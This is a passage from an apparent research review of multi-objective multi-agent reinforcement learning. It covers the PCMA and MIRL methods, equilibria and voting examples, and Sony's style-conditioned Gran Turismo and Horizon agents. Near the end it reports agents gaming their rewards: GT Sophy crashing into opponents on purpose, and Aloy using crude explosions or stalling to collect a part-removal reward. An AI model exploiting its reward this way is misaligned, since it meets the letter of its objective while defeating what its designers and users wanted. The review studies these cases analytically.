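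This assumption does most of the work. It requires each agent to lean already towards the objectives on which it helps the team more than its teammates do. Nothing in the algorithm guarantees this, since the diversity bonus rewards any difference between the agents, helpful or not, and the planner has to find the useful ones by trial and error. The result is also a first-order one, so it covers small training steps and doesn't show that the finished team will be better. (A second theorem shows that if the weights change slowly, the policies stay close to the moving equilibrium, provided that each training step brings them nearer to it.)

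A toy example by Wang and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. Two agents each choose a number, with some random noise. The team score is highest when the first number is 1 above the second and they add up to zero, so the best choice is ½ and −½. The guiding rewards pull each agent towards +1 and −1. If both agents have the same weights, training brings the team score to −1.5625 at best. With weights of (¾, ¼) for the first agent and (¼, ¾) for the second, it reaches the maximum of −1.5. Swapping these weights keeps the difference between them the same size, but the agents then stay at their starting point of zero, where the score is −1.75. At that point, the first term in the formula contributes 0.5η. The last term adds another 0.5η with the original weights but −0.5η after the swap, so the two terms cancel and the agents make no progress.

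Agents trained on the team score alone would also reach −1.5 in this example. The guiding rewards pull agents with equal weights away from the optimum, and the right separate weights prevent this. With those weights, the advantage of guiding rewards is speed, as the first small step improves the team score about twice as much as it would without them. This could matter a lot in tasks where untrained agents almost never succeed and so learn little from the team score.

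### PCMA's results

Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with three established methods on eight tasks, which they had modified to separate the team score from the guiding rewards. IPPO trains each agent independently with PPO, MAPPO adds a shared critic, and MADDPG is an older method whose critics also use information from all the agents. All three weighted the guiding rewards equally. The table shows averages over three training runs, with standard deviations, for PCMA and the best of the others.

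| Task | Measure | Best other method | PCMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents cover two landmarks | Success rate | 0.80 ± 0.00 (MAPPO) | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Four predators catch two prey | Success rate | 0.91 ± 0.05 (MAPPO) | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Four drones catch a target | Success rate | 0.87 ± 0.12 (MADDPG) | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
| Four drones escort a target | Reward | 33.72 ± 0.63 (MAPPO) | 34.27 ± 0.99 |
| Three walkers carry a package | Distance | 75.04 ± 21.28 (MADDPG) | 93.64 ± 31.47 |
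| StarCraft battle, map 3m | Success rate | 0.97 ± 0.05 (MAPPO) | 0.97 ± 0.05 |
| StarCraft battle, map 2s3z | Success rate | 0.97 ± 0.05 (MAPPO) | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| StarCraft battle, map 8m | Success rate | 0.80 ± 0.16 (MAPPO) | 0.87 ± 0.05 |

PCMA leads or ties everywhere, but only its lead on the landmark task is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

That task closely resembles the example with two specialists, because the team succeeds only if the agents cover different landmarks. The guiding rewards are the negative distances to the two landmarks. With equal weights, an agent minimises the sum of the distances, which is the same anywhere on the straight line between the landmarks, so it has no reason to go to either. If both agents share the same unequal weights, they head for the same landmark. PCMA's agents learned to prefer different landmarks. Among the predators, one learned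 to favour the first prey and another the second, while the other two weighted hunting and safety more evenly.

The traffic test was less encouraging. Up to ten cars crossed a CARLA junction without traffic lights, and the policy chose each car's target speed. The cars had no separate collision-avoidance software, so crash rates were high for every method. This version of PCMA was built on SAC, a standard single-agent algorithm, and had no Dirichlet planner. The researchers gave cars from the north and east weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, reversed these for cars from the south and west, and let training adjust them. With PCMA, 69.6% of cars completed their route, against 68.6% with plain SAC. SAC's result changed by 0.7 points when the team repeated its training, so the one-point difference is little evidence that PCMA is better.

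A second version added a training term that kept the two groups' weights apart. Its success rate was again about the same as SAC's (68.0% against 67.9%). Collisions fell from 32.1% to 23.3%, but the number of cars getting through per hour also fell, from 1,674 to 1,192. Separating the weights seems to have made the traffic more cautious without making it better overall, though the results varied widely between the three runs.

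PCMA has more networks than MAPPO, so its better scores might come from extra capacity. Wang and colleagues tested this on the landmark task with two altered versions of PCMA. One drew each agent's weights at random, and the other kept the planner but gave every agent the average of the weights drawn for the team, so it had the same capacity as the full method. They conclude that the planner's coordinated weights matter, not just random variety. They also found that a moderate diversity bonus sped up early learning, while a large one slowed it.

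The version with averaged weights is a good control, but the paper tests it on only one task with two agents. In the other seven tasks, PCMA differs from MAPPO in its planner, its extra critics and settings chosen for each task, and no experiment separates their effects.

### A trade-off that the user sets

PCMA's team score is fixed before training, so the user can't choose a trade-off. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of weights. The user sets the team's weights, for example 0.35 on completing the task and 0.65 on saving energy. Each agent also learns internal weights that guide its own training, but only the user's weights determine how good the team is.

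The MIRL method first estimates each agent's contribution. A critic estimates the team's value on each objective for the actions the agents took. MIRL then replaces one agent's action with eight alternatives drawn from that agent's policy, keeps the other agents' actions unchanged, and averages the critic's estimates for these alternatives. The agent's credit on each objective is the original estimate minus this average. For example, using invented numbers, a sprint towards a landmark might earn an agent a credit of 2 on the task and −1 on energy.

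1. The agent's internal weights merge its credits into one number. With weights of (0.35, 0.65) the sprint is worth 0.05, so training makes it more likely. With (0.30, 0.70) it is worth −0.10, and training makes it less likely.
2. The updated team acts again, and the program scores the new actions with the user's weights.
3. The program calculates how a small change to the internal weights in the first step would have affected that score, and moves them in the direction that improves it. This calculation is called a meta-gradient.

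The third step estimates how much the team gains when an agent learns to pursue a particular objective, which is almost the same quantity as *b*ᵢₖ in PCMA's theorem. The theorem assumes that the agents' weights already match these gains, whereas MIRL adjusts the weights to fit them.

In the static version, MIRL-S, each agent has one set of internal weights, which start close to the user's. In the dynamic version, MIRL-D, a small network computes new internal weights at every step from what the agent has observed so far.

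Xia and Herrmann tested both on four simple tasks in which two or three agents move around a plane. The agents have to cover landmarks (Spread), form a circle (Formation), line up (Line), or tell each other where to go (Reference). Saving energy is always the second objective, and in Reference sending messages also uses energy. The researchers trained a separate team for each of 21 settings of the user's weights, 0.05 apart. The user chooses among these teams, and a setting between two of them requires training another team or settling for a nearby one.

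The table gives the expected utility, which is the best available team's weighted score averaged over the range of user weights. MO-COMA is MIRL without the internal weights. All figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | MO-MIX | MO-COMA | MIRL-S | MIRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 36.44 ± 2.26 | 39.85 ± 0.08 | 40.02 ± 0.32 | 40.14 ± 0.25 |
| Formation | 39.21 ± 4.77 | 45.76 ± 0.20 | 45.85 ± 0.19 | 46.03 ± 0.25 |
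| Line | 35.32 ± 7.22 | 43.64 ± 0.33 | 43.71 ± 0.26 | 43.74 ± 0.26 |
| Reference | 46.02 ± 0.87 | 50.67 ± 0.18 | 50.81 ± 0.14 | 50.85 ± 0.21 |

MIRL-D beats MO-MIX by 3.7 to 8.4 points, but very little of this gain comes from internal weights. MO-COMA, which has no internal weights, achieves 92% to 99% of the gain.

The comparison with MO-MIX is also uneven. MO-MIX can't handle continuous actions, so its agents could only stay still or move in four directions, while the other methods' agents could move at any angle and strength. MO-MIX had to use one set of networks for all the user's weights, while the other methods trained 21 separate teams. A version of PPO with a shared critic, but without individual credit or internal weights, beat MO-MIX on all four tasks too, for example by 41.19 to 35.32 on Line. Hu and colleagues' finding that one weight-conditioned team can beat many separate ones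 may therefore depend on the task and the competing method.

### Better coordination or a bigger network

MIRL-S adds only two trainable numbers per agent to MO-COMA, so extra capacity can't explain its gains. But those gains are just 0.07 to 0.17 points, and with three runs per method they could be due to chance. All four are positive, which is modest evidence that internal weights help. MIRL-D gains another 0.03 to 0.18 points over MIRL-S, but it also has an additional network, and its actor receives the internal weights as an extra input. Xia and Herrmann didn't train a network of the same size without the meta-gradient, so part of this gain may come from extra capacity.

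They suggest that internal weights help most when agents must keep adjusting to each other, as in Spread, and least when roles are stable, as in Formation and Line. The expected utilities only partly support this, because MIRL-D's gain over MO-COMA is almost as large on Formation (0.27) as on Spread (0.29).

There is also reason to expect only small gains from separate weights. The user's utility is linear here, and each agent's credit accounts for its teammates' actions, so training every agent on its credits under the user's weights already pushes the team towards a higher score. Other internal weights can speed up learning or help the team escape a poor equilibrium, but they can't raise the best score the team could reach. Separate weights can help more in the landmark task in PCMA's tests, because its equal-weight guiding rewards don't indicate which landmark an agent should choose.

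### Who chooses

In MIRL, the user sets how much energy the team should save, and the agents learn during training how each should contribute. An agent's internal weights don't represent its own preferences, and they can differ from the user's weights. In two test runs of MIRL-D, the agents' internal weights changed from moment to moment while the user's weight on the task stayed at 0.35. A user who reset one agent's internal weights by hand could disrupt the team without getting the intended trade-off. Xia and Herrmann acknowledge that their tasks don't allow them to link changes in these weights to particular roles, so it would be premature to present the weights to users as an explanation of what each agent is doing.

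In PCMA, the designer makes the user's choice in advance by defining the team score. An operator who wants the predators to take fewer risks can't raise the weights on safety, because the planner sets them, and would have to change the team score and train again. This is a drawback if priorities change after training. Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning*, give such changes as a reason to look for sets of teams with different trade-offs. PCMA's planner could take the user's weights as an input, with the team score based on them, but Wang and colleagues don't test this.

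All of this assumes that the members have no stake of their own in the outcome. When they value the same result differently, their weights reflect their own preferences as well as serving the team's goal.

*MOSMAC* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test of changing roles. In its StarCraft II tasks, a team completes a series of linked subtasks while balancing combat, safety and navigation. These tasks were difficult for the nine multi-agent algorithms tested, especially the longer tasks. PCMA's StarCraft tests were single battles and MIRL's episodes lasted only 25 steps, so neither method has had to reassign its agents over a long mission.

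## Teams whose members value the same results differently

Friends who book a holiday together all get the same hotel at the same price, but one may care most about the beach and another about nearby museums. No single set of weights describes what such a group wants, so someone has to decide what counts as a good joint policy before training agents for it.

### Whose rewards and whose utility

The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* classifies these problems by their rewards and their utilities. The members may receive the same reward vector, or each may receive a different one. The choice of policy may depend on one utility for the whole team, each member's own utility, or social welfare, which is a formula for scoring the outcome for the group.

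| Rewards | Utility | Example | A good joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Team | A football team | Has the highest team utility |
| Shared | Individual | Friends choosing a holiday | Is one that nobody wants to leave, or that everyone has agreed to |
| Shared | Social welfare | A travel agent who wants the friends' holiday to be fair | Has the highest social welfare |
| Individual | Individual | Commuters who each choose a taxi or a train | Is one that no commuter, or group of commuters, wants to leave |
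| Individual | Social welfare | An auction run for the public benefit | Has the highest social welfare, with payments that make honest bids worthwhile |

The survey leaves out the case of individual rewards with a team utility. Even if all members have the same utility function, they get different utilities when their rewards differ.

When each member has their own utility, the usual requirement is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own policy. However, another outcome may be better for everyone. In the survey's commuting example, a taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, a train ticket costs 5 and takes 30 minutes, and two people who share a taxi split the fare equally. Suppose a minute is worth 0.50 to Ana and 0.20 to Ben. Counting both fare and time, Ben's total cost is 11 by train and 12 in a shared taxi, so he takes the train. Ana's is then 20 by train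 and 25 in a taxi alone, so she takes the train too. If they shared a taxi and Ana paid 13 of the fare, her total would be 18 and Ben's 9, so both would be better off. The survey therefore also considers negotiation, which can reach better outcomes than an equilibrium if the deal is binding.

### A game without an equilibrium

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) prove in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* that there may be no equilibrium when members judge average results. Their example is a small game that can be retold as gardening. Iris and Bram share a garden and have two beds each. Every spring, each chooses to plant 0, 1 or 2 of their own beds with vegetables and the rest with flowers. If *k* is the total number of vegetable beds, both get the same result, (4 − *k*, *k*), the numbers of flower beds and vegetable beds. Iris's utility is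 the sum of the squares of these numbers, so she likes a garden that is mostly flowers or mostly vegetables. Bram's utility is their product, so he likes a balance.

| *k* | Result | Iris | Bram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |

Suppose first that both care about the average garden over many years, which is the SER criterion. They may choose at random each spring. Let *m* be Iris's average number of vegetable beds and *n* Bram's, both between 0 and 2, and let *K* = *m* + *n*. The average result is (4 − *K*, *K*), so the utilities are

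$$u_{\text{Iris}} = (4-K)^2 + K^2 = 8 + 2(K-2)^2,$$

$$u_{\text{Bram}} = K(4-K) = 4 - (K-2)^2.$$

Bram wants *K* to be exactly 2, and he can always achieve this by choosing *n* = 2 − *m*. *K* must therefore be 2 in any equilibrium, which gives Iris a utility of 8. But Iris can then raise her utility to at least 10 by moving *K* at least 1 away from 2. She can do this by planting only flowers if *n* is 1 or less, or only vegetables if it is 1 or more. So no pair of policies is stable, even with random choices.

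Now suppose they judge each summer's garden separately, which is the ESR criterion. The table then gives the utilities of an ordinary game with one number per player. John Nash proved that every such game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. In an equilibrium of this game, Bram always plants one bed of vegetables, and Iris tosses a coin each spring to choose between none and two. When Bram plants one bed, Iris gets 10 from either of her choices and would get only 8 from planting one. When Iris tosses her coin, Bram gets 3 from planting one, whereas planting none or two would give him 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2.

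Rădulescu and colleagues report this equilibrium. It fails under SER because the average garden, (2, 2), is worth 8 to Iris, and she could get 10 by always planting flowers. With linear utilities, where the two criteria agree, an equilibrium always exists.

Team members can use different criteria. If Iris judges each summer's result and Bram judges the average result, the equilibrium still exists, and Bram gets his maximum of 4. If Iris judges the average and Bram judges each summer, there is again no equilibrium. Iris always wants to plant only flowers or only vegetables. Bram then wants to plant the opposite, and once he does, Iris wants to switch.

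Rădulescu and colleagues also tried adding a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations are stable, forming a correlated equilibrium, if no player gains by ignoring theirs. In their example, the mediator tells Bram to plant one bed of vegetables and tells Iris to plant none (with a probability of 75%) or two (25%). Each player judges the average result given their own recommendation. Bram's utility is 3.75, and no other single action gives him more. This stability check leaves out random choices, though, and Bram could reach 4 by tossing a coin between one bed and two. If the mediator instead gives Iris her two recommendations with equal probability, neither player can gain, even by choosing randomly. This works only while the recommendation stays the same from round to round. If it changes every round and the players judge the average over all rounds,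 this game has no correlated equilibrium either.

### Random choices as single actions

Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, explain such failures by treating each way of randomising as a single action in a new game. For instance, "plant no vegetables with a probability of 30% and two beds with 70%" becomes one action, and its payoff is the utility of the average result. In the new game, each player's payoff is a single number and there are infinitely many actions. Economists have long studied such games, for example to model firms that can set any price.

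In the garden, only the averages matter, so in the translated game Iris picks a number *m* from 0 to 2, Bram picks *n* from the same range, and the two formulas above give their payoffs. An equilibrium of the original game corresponds to an equilibrium of the translated game in which each player picks one number without randomising. Even ordinary games often lack such an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has an equilibrium only if the players randomise.

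A player randomises in the new game by choosing at random between ways of randomising, which Röpke and colleagues call a hierarchical strategy. Suppose Iris tosses a coin once and then plants only flowers, or only vegetables, for the next ten years, while Bram always plants one vegetable bed. Iris's ten-year average is (3, 1) or (1, 3), worth 10 to her either way. If she tossed the coin every spring, her average would tend towards (2, 2), worth 8. Bram expects 3, and no other plan made in advance gives him more. Röpke and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies if the utility functions are continuous.

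But the equilibrium depends on the players committing to their strategies, because after a summer or two Bram can see which way the coin fell and restore the balance. Röpke and colleagues suggest that hierarchical strategies suit situations where nobody can change strategy later, such as auctions in which bidders submit their strategies to an automated auctioneer before the first round.

The translation also gives a condition under which no commitment is needed. In the thesis, Röpke shows that an ordinary equilibrium exists if every utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that the user never likes the average of two results less than both results. Bram's utility function meets this condition, but Iris's doesn't, because she values the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 8 and each of the two at 16. Many ordinary preferences are quasiconcave, including all linear ones,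 so games like the garden may be uncommon in practice.

Algorithms for one kind of game can also be adapted to the other. Röpke and colleagues adapted fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's past behaviour, and tested it on a two-player game whose solution is known. In 1,000 trials of 200 rounds, the players came close to the equilibrium after about 100 rounds. However, translating a game with infinitely many actions into a multi-objective game requires suitable ranges of actions, and a bad choice can create false solutions. In the true equilibria of a pricing game between two firms, one firm charges about 2.17 and the other about 25.16. When the researchers limited prices to between 4 and 30, both firms settled on 22.99, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

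These results help a designer predict what a group will do, but they all assume that everyone's utility function is known, so they don't help a group that has yet to find out what its members want.

### Choosing together

If all members receive the same results and prefer more of each objective, they can compute the Pareto front together. They agree to drop the dominated options and can disagree only about which of the remaining ones to choose. With individual rewards, they have no common front, because a joint policy may be on the front for one member and dominated for another.

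Suppose Ana, Ben and two colleagues who share Ana's weights have to travel to work together. They can take the metro, the tram or the river boat, with the utilities calculated in the first example.

| Option | Ana and each colleague | Ben | Sum for all four | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 7.6 | 4.1 | 26.9 | 4.1 |
| Tram | 6.8 | 6.3 | 26.7 | 6.3 |
| River boat | 3.4 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 3.4 |

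The metro wins a majority vote by three to one and has the highest total utility. The tram wins if the rule is to maximise either the lowest utility or the product of the four utilities. The survey mentions averaging the members' weights as a possible default compromise. For linear utilities, this always gives the same answer as maximising total utility, here the metro, so it can leave a minority badly off. Choosing a welfare formula is a judgement about fairness that cannot be calculated from the members' weights.

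Majority votes between pairs of options can also run in a circle when there are more than two objectives. Suppose three options score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three objectives, and each of three voters cares about only one objective, different for each voter. The first option beats the second by two votes to one, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. This cannot happen with two objectives, linear utilities and an odd number of voters, because the voter with the middle weight is always on the winning side.

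Lorenz dominance lets a team compare results without choosing a single formula. It applies when each objective is the benefit to one member, and it assumes that moving some benefit from a better-off member to a worse-off one is an improvement as long as the total stays the same. Each result's benefits are sorted from lowest to highest and converted to running totals. One result dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. For example, (5, 5) has running totals of 5 and 10, so it dominates (8, 2), which has totals of 2 and 10. But (9, 4) has totals of 4 and 13, so neither it nor (5, 5) dominates the other. Lorenz dominance therefore shortens the list of results, but the members still have to negotiate over those that remain.

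Negotiations may also never reach a stable agreement. The survey describes a theorem about groups whose members can form smaller coalitions, where everyone in a coalition receives the same reward vector. A stable division into coalitions always exists when there is one objective but may not when there are two, even if all utilities are linear and the members' weights differ only slightly.

For example, suppose three people each want a partner for a two-person project, which they judge on pay and interest. Working alone or as a trio is worth almost nothing to them. Ada and Bea would get (4, 6) together, Bea and Cal (5, 7), and Ada and Cal (8, 3). Ada's weight on pay is 0.2, Bea's 0.5 and Cal's 0.8, with the rest on interest. Ada then prefers Bea to Cal (5.6 against 4.0), Bea prefers Cal to Ada (6.0 against 5.0), and Cal prefers Ada to Bea (7.0 against 5.4). Whichever pair forms, one member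 would rather work with the third person, who would accept to avoid working alone. If all three cared only about pay, Ada and Cal would team up and neither would want to leave.

### Two drivers at a junction

Drivers who meet at a junction also have to settle on a joint policy, but they can't negotiate first. In *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues (2023) built a test problem for this from DeepDrive Zero, a simple driving simulator that its developers had abandoned. In one scenario, two cars approach a junction from different directions, and one has to turn left across the path of the other, which has to go straight on. This situation is among the hardest for both human and automated drivers.

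The original simulator combined everything into a single reward. Ajridi and colleagues split this into six numbers for each car: progress towards the destination, arrival, g-force, jerk, collisions and lane violations. In the survey's terms, these are individual rewards, and each driver can have a separate utility function. Each car learns independently and treats the other as part of its surroundings, so the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply.

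The researchers mainly use the SER criterion and allow non-linear utilities, the combination under which Iris and Bram had no equilibrium. SER may suit the owner of a taxi fleet, but ESR would suit a passenger better.

Even if equilibria exist, the drivers may disagree about which one to follow. Suppose both are in a hurry and neither wants to crash. It is stable for either car to go first while the other waits. Traffic law settles which one goes first by requiring the car turning left to give way. This social choice is made in advance and doesn't depend on knowing either driver's weights.

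### Public problems and honest answers

Rădulescu (2024), in *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, argues that most problems of public importance involve several goals and several groups who weigh them differently. Examples include climate policy, traffic, taxation and infrastructure. Rădulescu calls for decision-support tools that handle both features together and are transparent enough for people to oversee the result.

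The paper takes the missing equilibria as a sign that strong disagreement can prevent stable outcomes unless people negotiate or sign contracts. The examples above suggest, however, that measuring how far apart people's preferences are won't show whether a group can reach a stable agreement. Iris and Bram disagree completely under both criteria, since Iris's utility plus twice Bram's is always 16 when both use the same criterion, yet an equilibrium exists when they judge each summer rather than the average. The equilibrium disappears when averaging is combined with Iris's taste for extremes. In the coalition theorem, even a slight disagreement is enough to prevent a stable outcome.

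Rădulescu also describes an experiment with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that everyone shares. The researchers treated the money a player kept and the player's share of the pot as separate objectives, and gave the players different attitudes to risk. Risk-seeking players could increase cooperation, but a group with mixed attitudes sometimes failed to cooperate even when cooperation was in everyone's interest.

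The evidence so far comes from problems much smaller than climate policy. Rădulescu acknowledges that the theory mostly covers one-shot games with known utilities. Researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as a solution when team members have individual rewards and unknown utilities.

A public body also has to rely on people to report their own preferences, and they may have reasons to misstate them. In the group of four commuters, Ben's true weight on time is 0.3, and the rule that maximises the sum of utilities picks the metro. If Ben claims not to care about time, the reported sum falls to 24.8 for the metro and 26.4 for the tram. The tram then wins, and Ben's true utility rises from 4.1 to 6.3. If the others expect him to do this, they have a reason to exaggerate too.

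Mechanism design, a branch of economics, deals with this through payments. A standard scheme charges each member for the loss that their answer causes the others. Ben's exaggeration lowers the utility of each of the other three members by 0.8, or 2.4 in total. If one point of utility is worth one euro to everybody, Ben would pay 2.40 euros for a gain worth 2.20 euros, so exaggerating would leave him worse off.

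Similarly, the survey describes a road toll that charges drivers for the extra congestion they cause. Drivers who weigh time and money differently then learn to choose routes that are best for traffic as a whole, provided they all use the same learning method. Payments can also help when a public authority hasn't settled on its own weights. In a tender for road maintenance, they give contractors a reason to report their costs honestly whatever weight the authority puts on traffic delays. The authority can therefore compute a coverage set first and choose the weight after seeing the results.

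According to the survey, these schemes typically need policies that are guaranteed to be optimal or nearly so, but trained neural networks rarely come with such a guarantee. The schemes also need people to state their preferences exactly, which is as hard here as it is for a passenger setting weights in a car.

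## Racing and combat games in which the player sets the agent's style

A player can choose a game character's style without anyone else's agreement, and the worst result of a poor choice is a lost race or battle. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built at Sony for two commercial games. One races in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving simulation. The other plays Aloy, the heroine of the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, who fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. The player asks for a style, such as saving the tyres or fighting with the spear, and can change the request while the agent is playing.

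### A fixed task with styles added to it

The reward at each step has two parts:

$$r(s,a;\boldsymbol{\theta}) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_i \theta_i\, r_{\text{style } i}(s,a).$$

The task reward never changes. In Horizon, it mainly rewards damage to the enemy and penalises Aloy's death and leaving the combat area. Each style has its own reward, such as one for damage done with the spear, and a weight θ that the player sets. A weight of zero switches the style off, and a negative weight discourages it. The weights don't have to add up to one.

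The design builds on universal value function approximators, networks that estimate future reward from both a state and a goal, so that one network can serve many goals. Sony's version replaces the goal with the style settings. Both the actor and the critic receive these settings as inputs, as in the weight-conditioned policies for trucks and cars, but Sony's critic estimates the merged reward directly instead of keeping a separate value for each objective.

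A style setting can also be a target instead of a weight. The team trained a simulated humanoid to walk with a requested arm pose and a requested step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres, rewarding it according to how closely it matched the request. After training, it met each kind of request about 95% of the time.

The designers choose the range of each weight, and the ranges vary widely. In Horizon, the highest weight on damage with the Icestorm Boltblaster is 30, while the highest for the Skykiller, which throws explosive spikes, is 0.3. The agent already favours the Skykiller, so a small bonus is presumably enough. A player would learn little from comparing these numbers, so a dial showing each weight as a percentage of its maximum would make more sense.

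### Learning many styles from the same battles

Each training battle has one fixed style request. The program stores every step and later trains the network on a random sample of them. For each sampled step, it also draws four other style settings at random and recalculates the reward under each. Capobianco and colleagues call this task impersonation.

Suppose Aloy does 100 points of damage with the Skykiller. The style reward is 30 if the weight for that weapon is at its maximum of 0.3, −30 if it is at its minimum of −0.3, and zero if only the spear style is active. The task reward is the same in all three cases. The network can therefore learn about several styles from a single shot. The new settings come from the same distribution as the original requests, which avoids the narrowing that affected the hopping robot.

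Relabelling can't teach an agent much about actions it never takes, as in the earlier example of a cart that avoids the mines. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme version in which the agent always acts for one main goal and learns about other goals only by re-scoring that experience. On three simulated bodies, the average score on other goals rose from 0.26 to 0.58, close to the score of an agent that had practised those goals and had three times as much experience. These results are better than Capobianco and colleagues suggest when they say that the resulting policy generalises poorly to the other goals without further training. But the agent did worse the further the requested goal was from the main one, so it makes sense that Sony's agent practises every style.

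The choice of style settings used in training also matters. In Gran Turismo, the program draws the settings independently. Horizon has 18 style weights, and many of the styles conflict. For example, Aloy can't use the spear and a bow for the same attack. In 87% of training battles, the program therefore draws a weight for one style from that style's range and sets the others to zero. It sets all the weights to zero in 3% of battles and draws all 18 independently in the remaining 10%.

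To find out which of these choices mattered, the team retrained the Horizon agent with one change at a time and tested it against the two hardest enemies. Removing the relabelling lowered both the win rate and adherence to the requested style. With one extra setting per step, the agent did better than with none but won less often than the full version, which used four. The agent also did much worse when all 18 weights were drawn independently in every battle, although the test requested only one style at a time, which favoured the original method.

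Training each style only at the exact weight used in the test worked less well than varying the weight. This result was less expected, since matching the test weight should have been ideal preparation. Balancing the stored experience across styles made almost no difference.

### Tyres, fuel and drifting

The racing agent is a version of GT Sophy, which beat a team of four top human players in October 2021. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the team spent years balancing the eight parts of GT Sophy's reward by hand. A week before the agent's first public event, testers found it was crashing into opponents on purpose, and the team had to redesign the reward and train new agents within days.

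Style settings allow some adjustments without retraining. On the Lago Maggiore circuit, Capobianco and colleagues tested penalties for tyre wear and fuel use. With the strongest settings, the car could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but each lap took 2 to 3 seconds longer. The team trained several variants with different maximum penalties, so a single network may not cover the whole range.

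Whether saving tyres makes the driver faster overall depends on the length of the race. Suppose that tyres last 10 laps at full speed and a pit stop takes 25 seconds. In a 16-lap race, the driver can avoid the only stop by making the tyres last 60% longer, but driving 2.5 seconds a lap slower to do so loses 40 seconds. In a 12-lap race, the tyres need to last only 20% longer. If that slows the driver by half a second a lap, the driver loses 6 seconds and saves 25. The player therefore needs mild settings as well as the extremes, and has to find the weight that makes the tyres last just long enough.

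A negative weight on tyre saving rewards the agent for wearing the tyres out. According to the main text of the study, this produces drifting, in which the car slides through corners with its rear wheels spinning. According to the appendix, however, the drifting agent has four weights of its own, which control how much the front and rear tyres slip, and it trained on another track with another car. The designers may therefore have planned drifting as a separate style, rather than getting it simply by making the tyre-saving weight negative.

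The player controls the agent's aggressiveness by setting how much room the car should leave to its opponents, up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. The agent receives a penalty for coming closer. With smaller sideways margins, it gained more places when it started at the back and defended its lead better when it started in front, but it also had more collisions. The testers had objected to deliberate crashing in 2021, so designers still need to decide how aggressive a setting to offer. The version that Sony released in March 2025 let players choose cars, tracks and the rates of tyre and fuel consumption, which are race settings rather than controls over the agent's style.

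### Aloy's 57,000 battles

The team tested 20 styles in Horizon: one for each of the 18 weights, a default with all weights at zero, and a "No Skykiller" style with a negative weight on that weapon. Active weights were set to about 95% of their maximum, or of their minimum for "No Skykiller". The team trained five agents from different random starting points. Each agent fought ten battles in every style against each of 19 enemies in each of three places, for a total of 57,000 battles.

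The style score is the share of damage that fits the request. For styles that involve removing parts of a machine, it is the share of those parts that Aloy removes.

| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 1.00 |
| One of six weapons | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Melee (the spear) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Acid, adhesive, fire or frost | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
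| Purgewater | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Plasma | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Removing canisters, weapons or shields | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

The agent follows requests for a weapon almost perfectly. The elemental styles are harder because damage counts only while the enemy is in the right state, such as burning or stunned, and Aloy has to cause that state first. In the default style, the Skykiller did about three quarters of the damage. When the request discouraged its use, the agent switched to other weapons and still won 97% of its battles.

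The team also varied the weights of six styles and plotted the win rate against the style score. As the melee weight rose, the win rate fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. A player can use such a graph to decide how many defeats to accept for a purer style. The 0.4 is hard to reconcile with the 0.83 in the main test. Either the win rate drops sharply in the last few per cent of the weight's range, or the two tests used different enemies.

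The choice of style also matters more in a hard fight than an average over 19 enemies shows. The agent beats the smaller machines almost regardless of style, but across many styles combined it won fewer than 60% of its battles against the Slaughterspine, the hardest enemy.

### Blowing the parts off

Machines in Horizon carry shields, weapons and canisters that Aloy can shoot off, and three of the styles call for this. The reward counted a part as removed even if she destroyed it, and the agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosive spikes, which often take off several parts at once. It removed about twice as many parts as in other styles, so choosing the style did change its behaviour. But the explosions were a poor way to remove only certain kinds of part, and a player who wanted precise shooting would be disappointed.

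Raising the weight can't fix this, because it increases the reward for explosions and for careful shots equally. The car in Tartu that drove around the end of a stop line had the same kind of problem. In Horizon, a player could try combining the request with a negative weight on the Skykiller. This is possible only because the designers happened to give the weapon its own style, and the agent might find another crude method. A proper solution would be to retrain the agent with a reward only for parts that come off intact.

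The size of the reward for removing parts also caused trouble. Removing a part earned as much as doing 1,000 points of damage, while the weakest machine, the Burrower, has only 95 points of health. In 1,140 recorded battles against Burrowers, the agent never lost but ran out of time in 57. Capobianco and colleagues think it was chasing the machine around, looking for the perfect shot.

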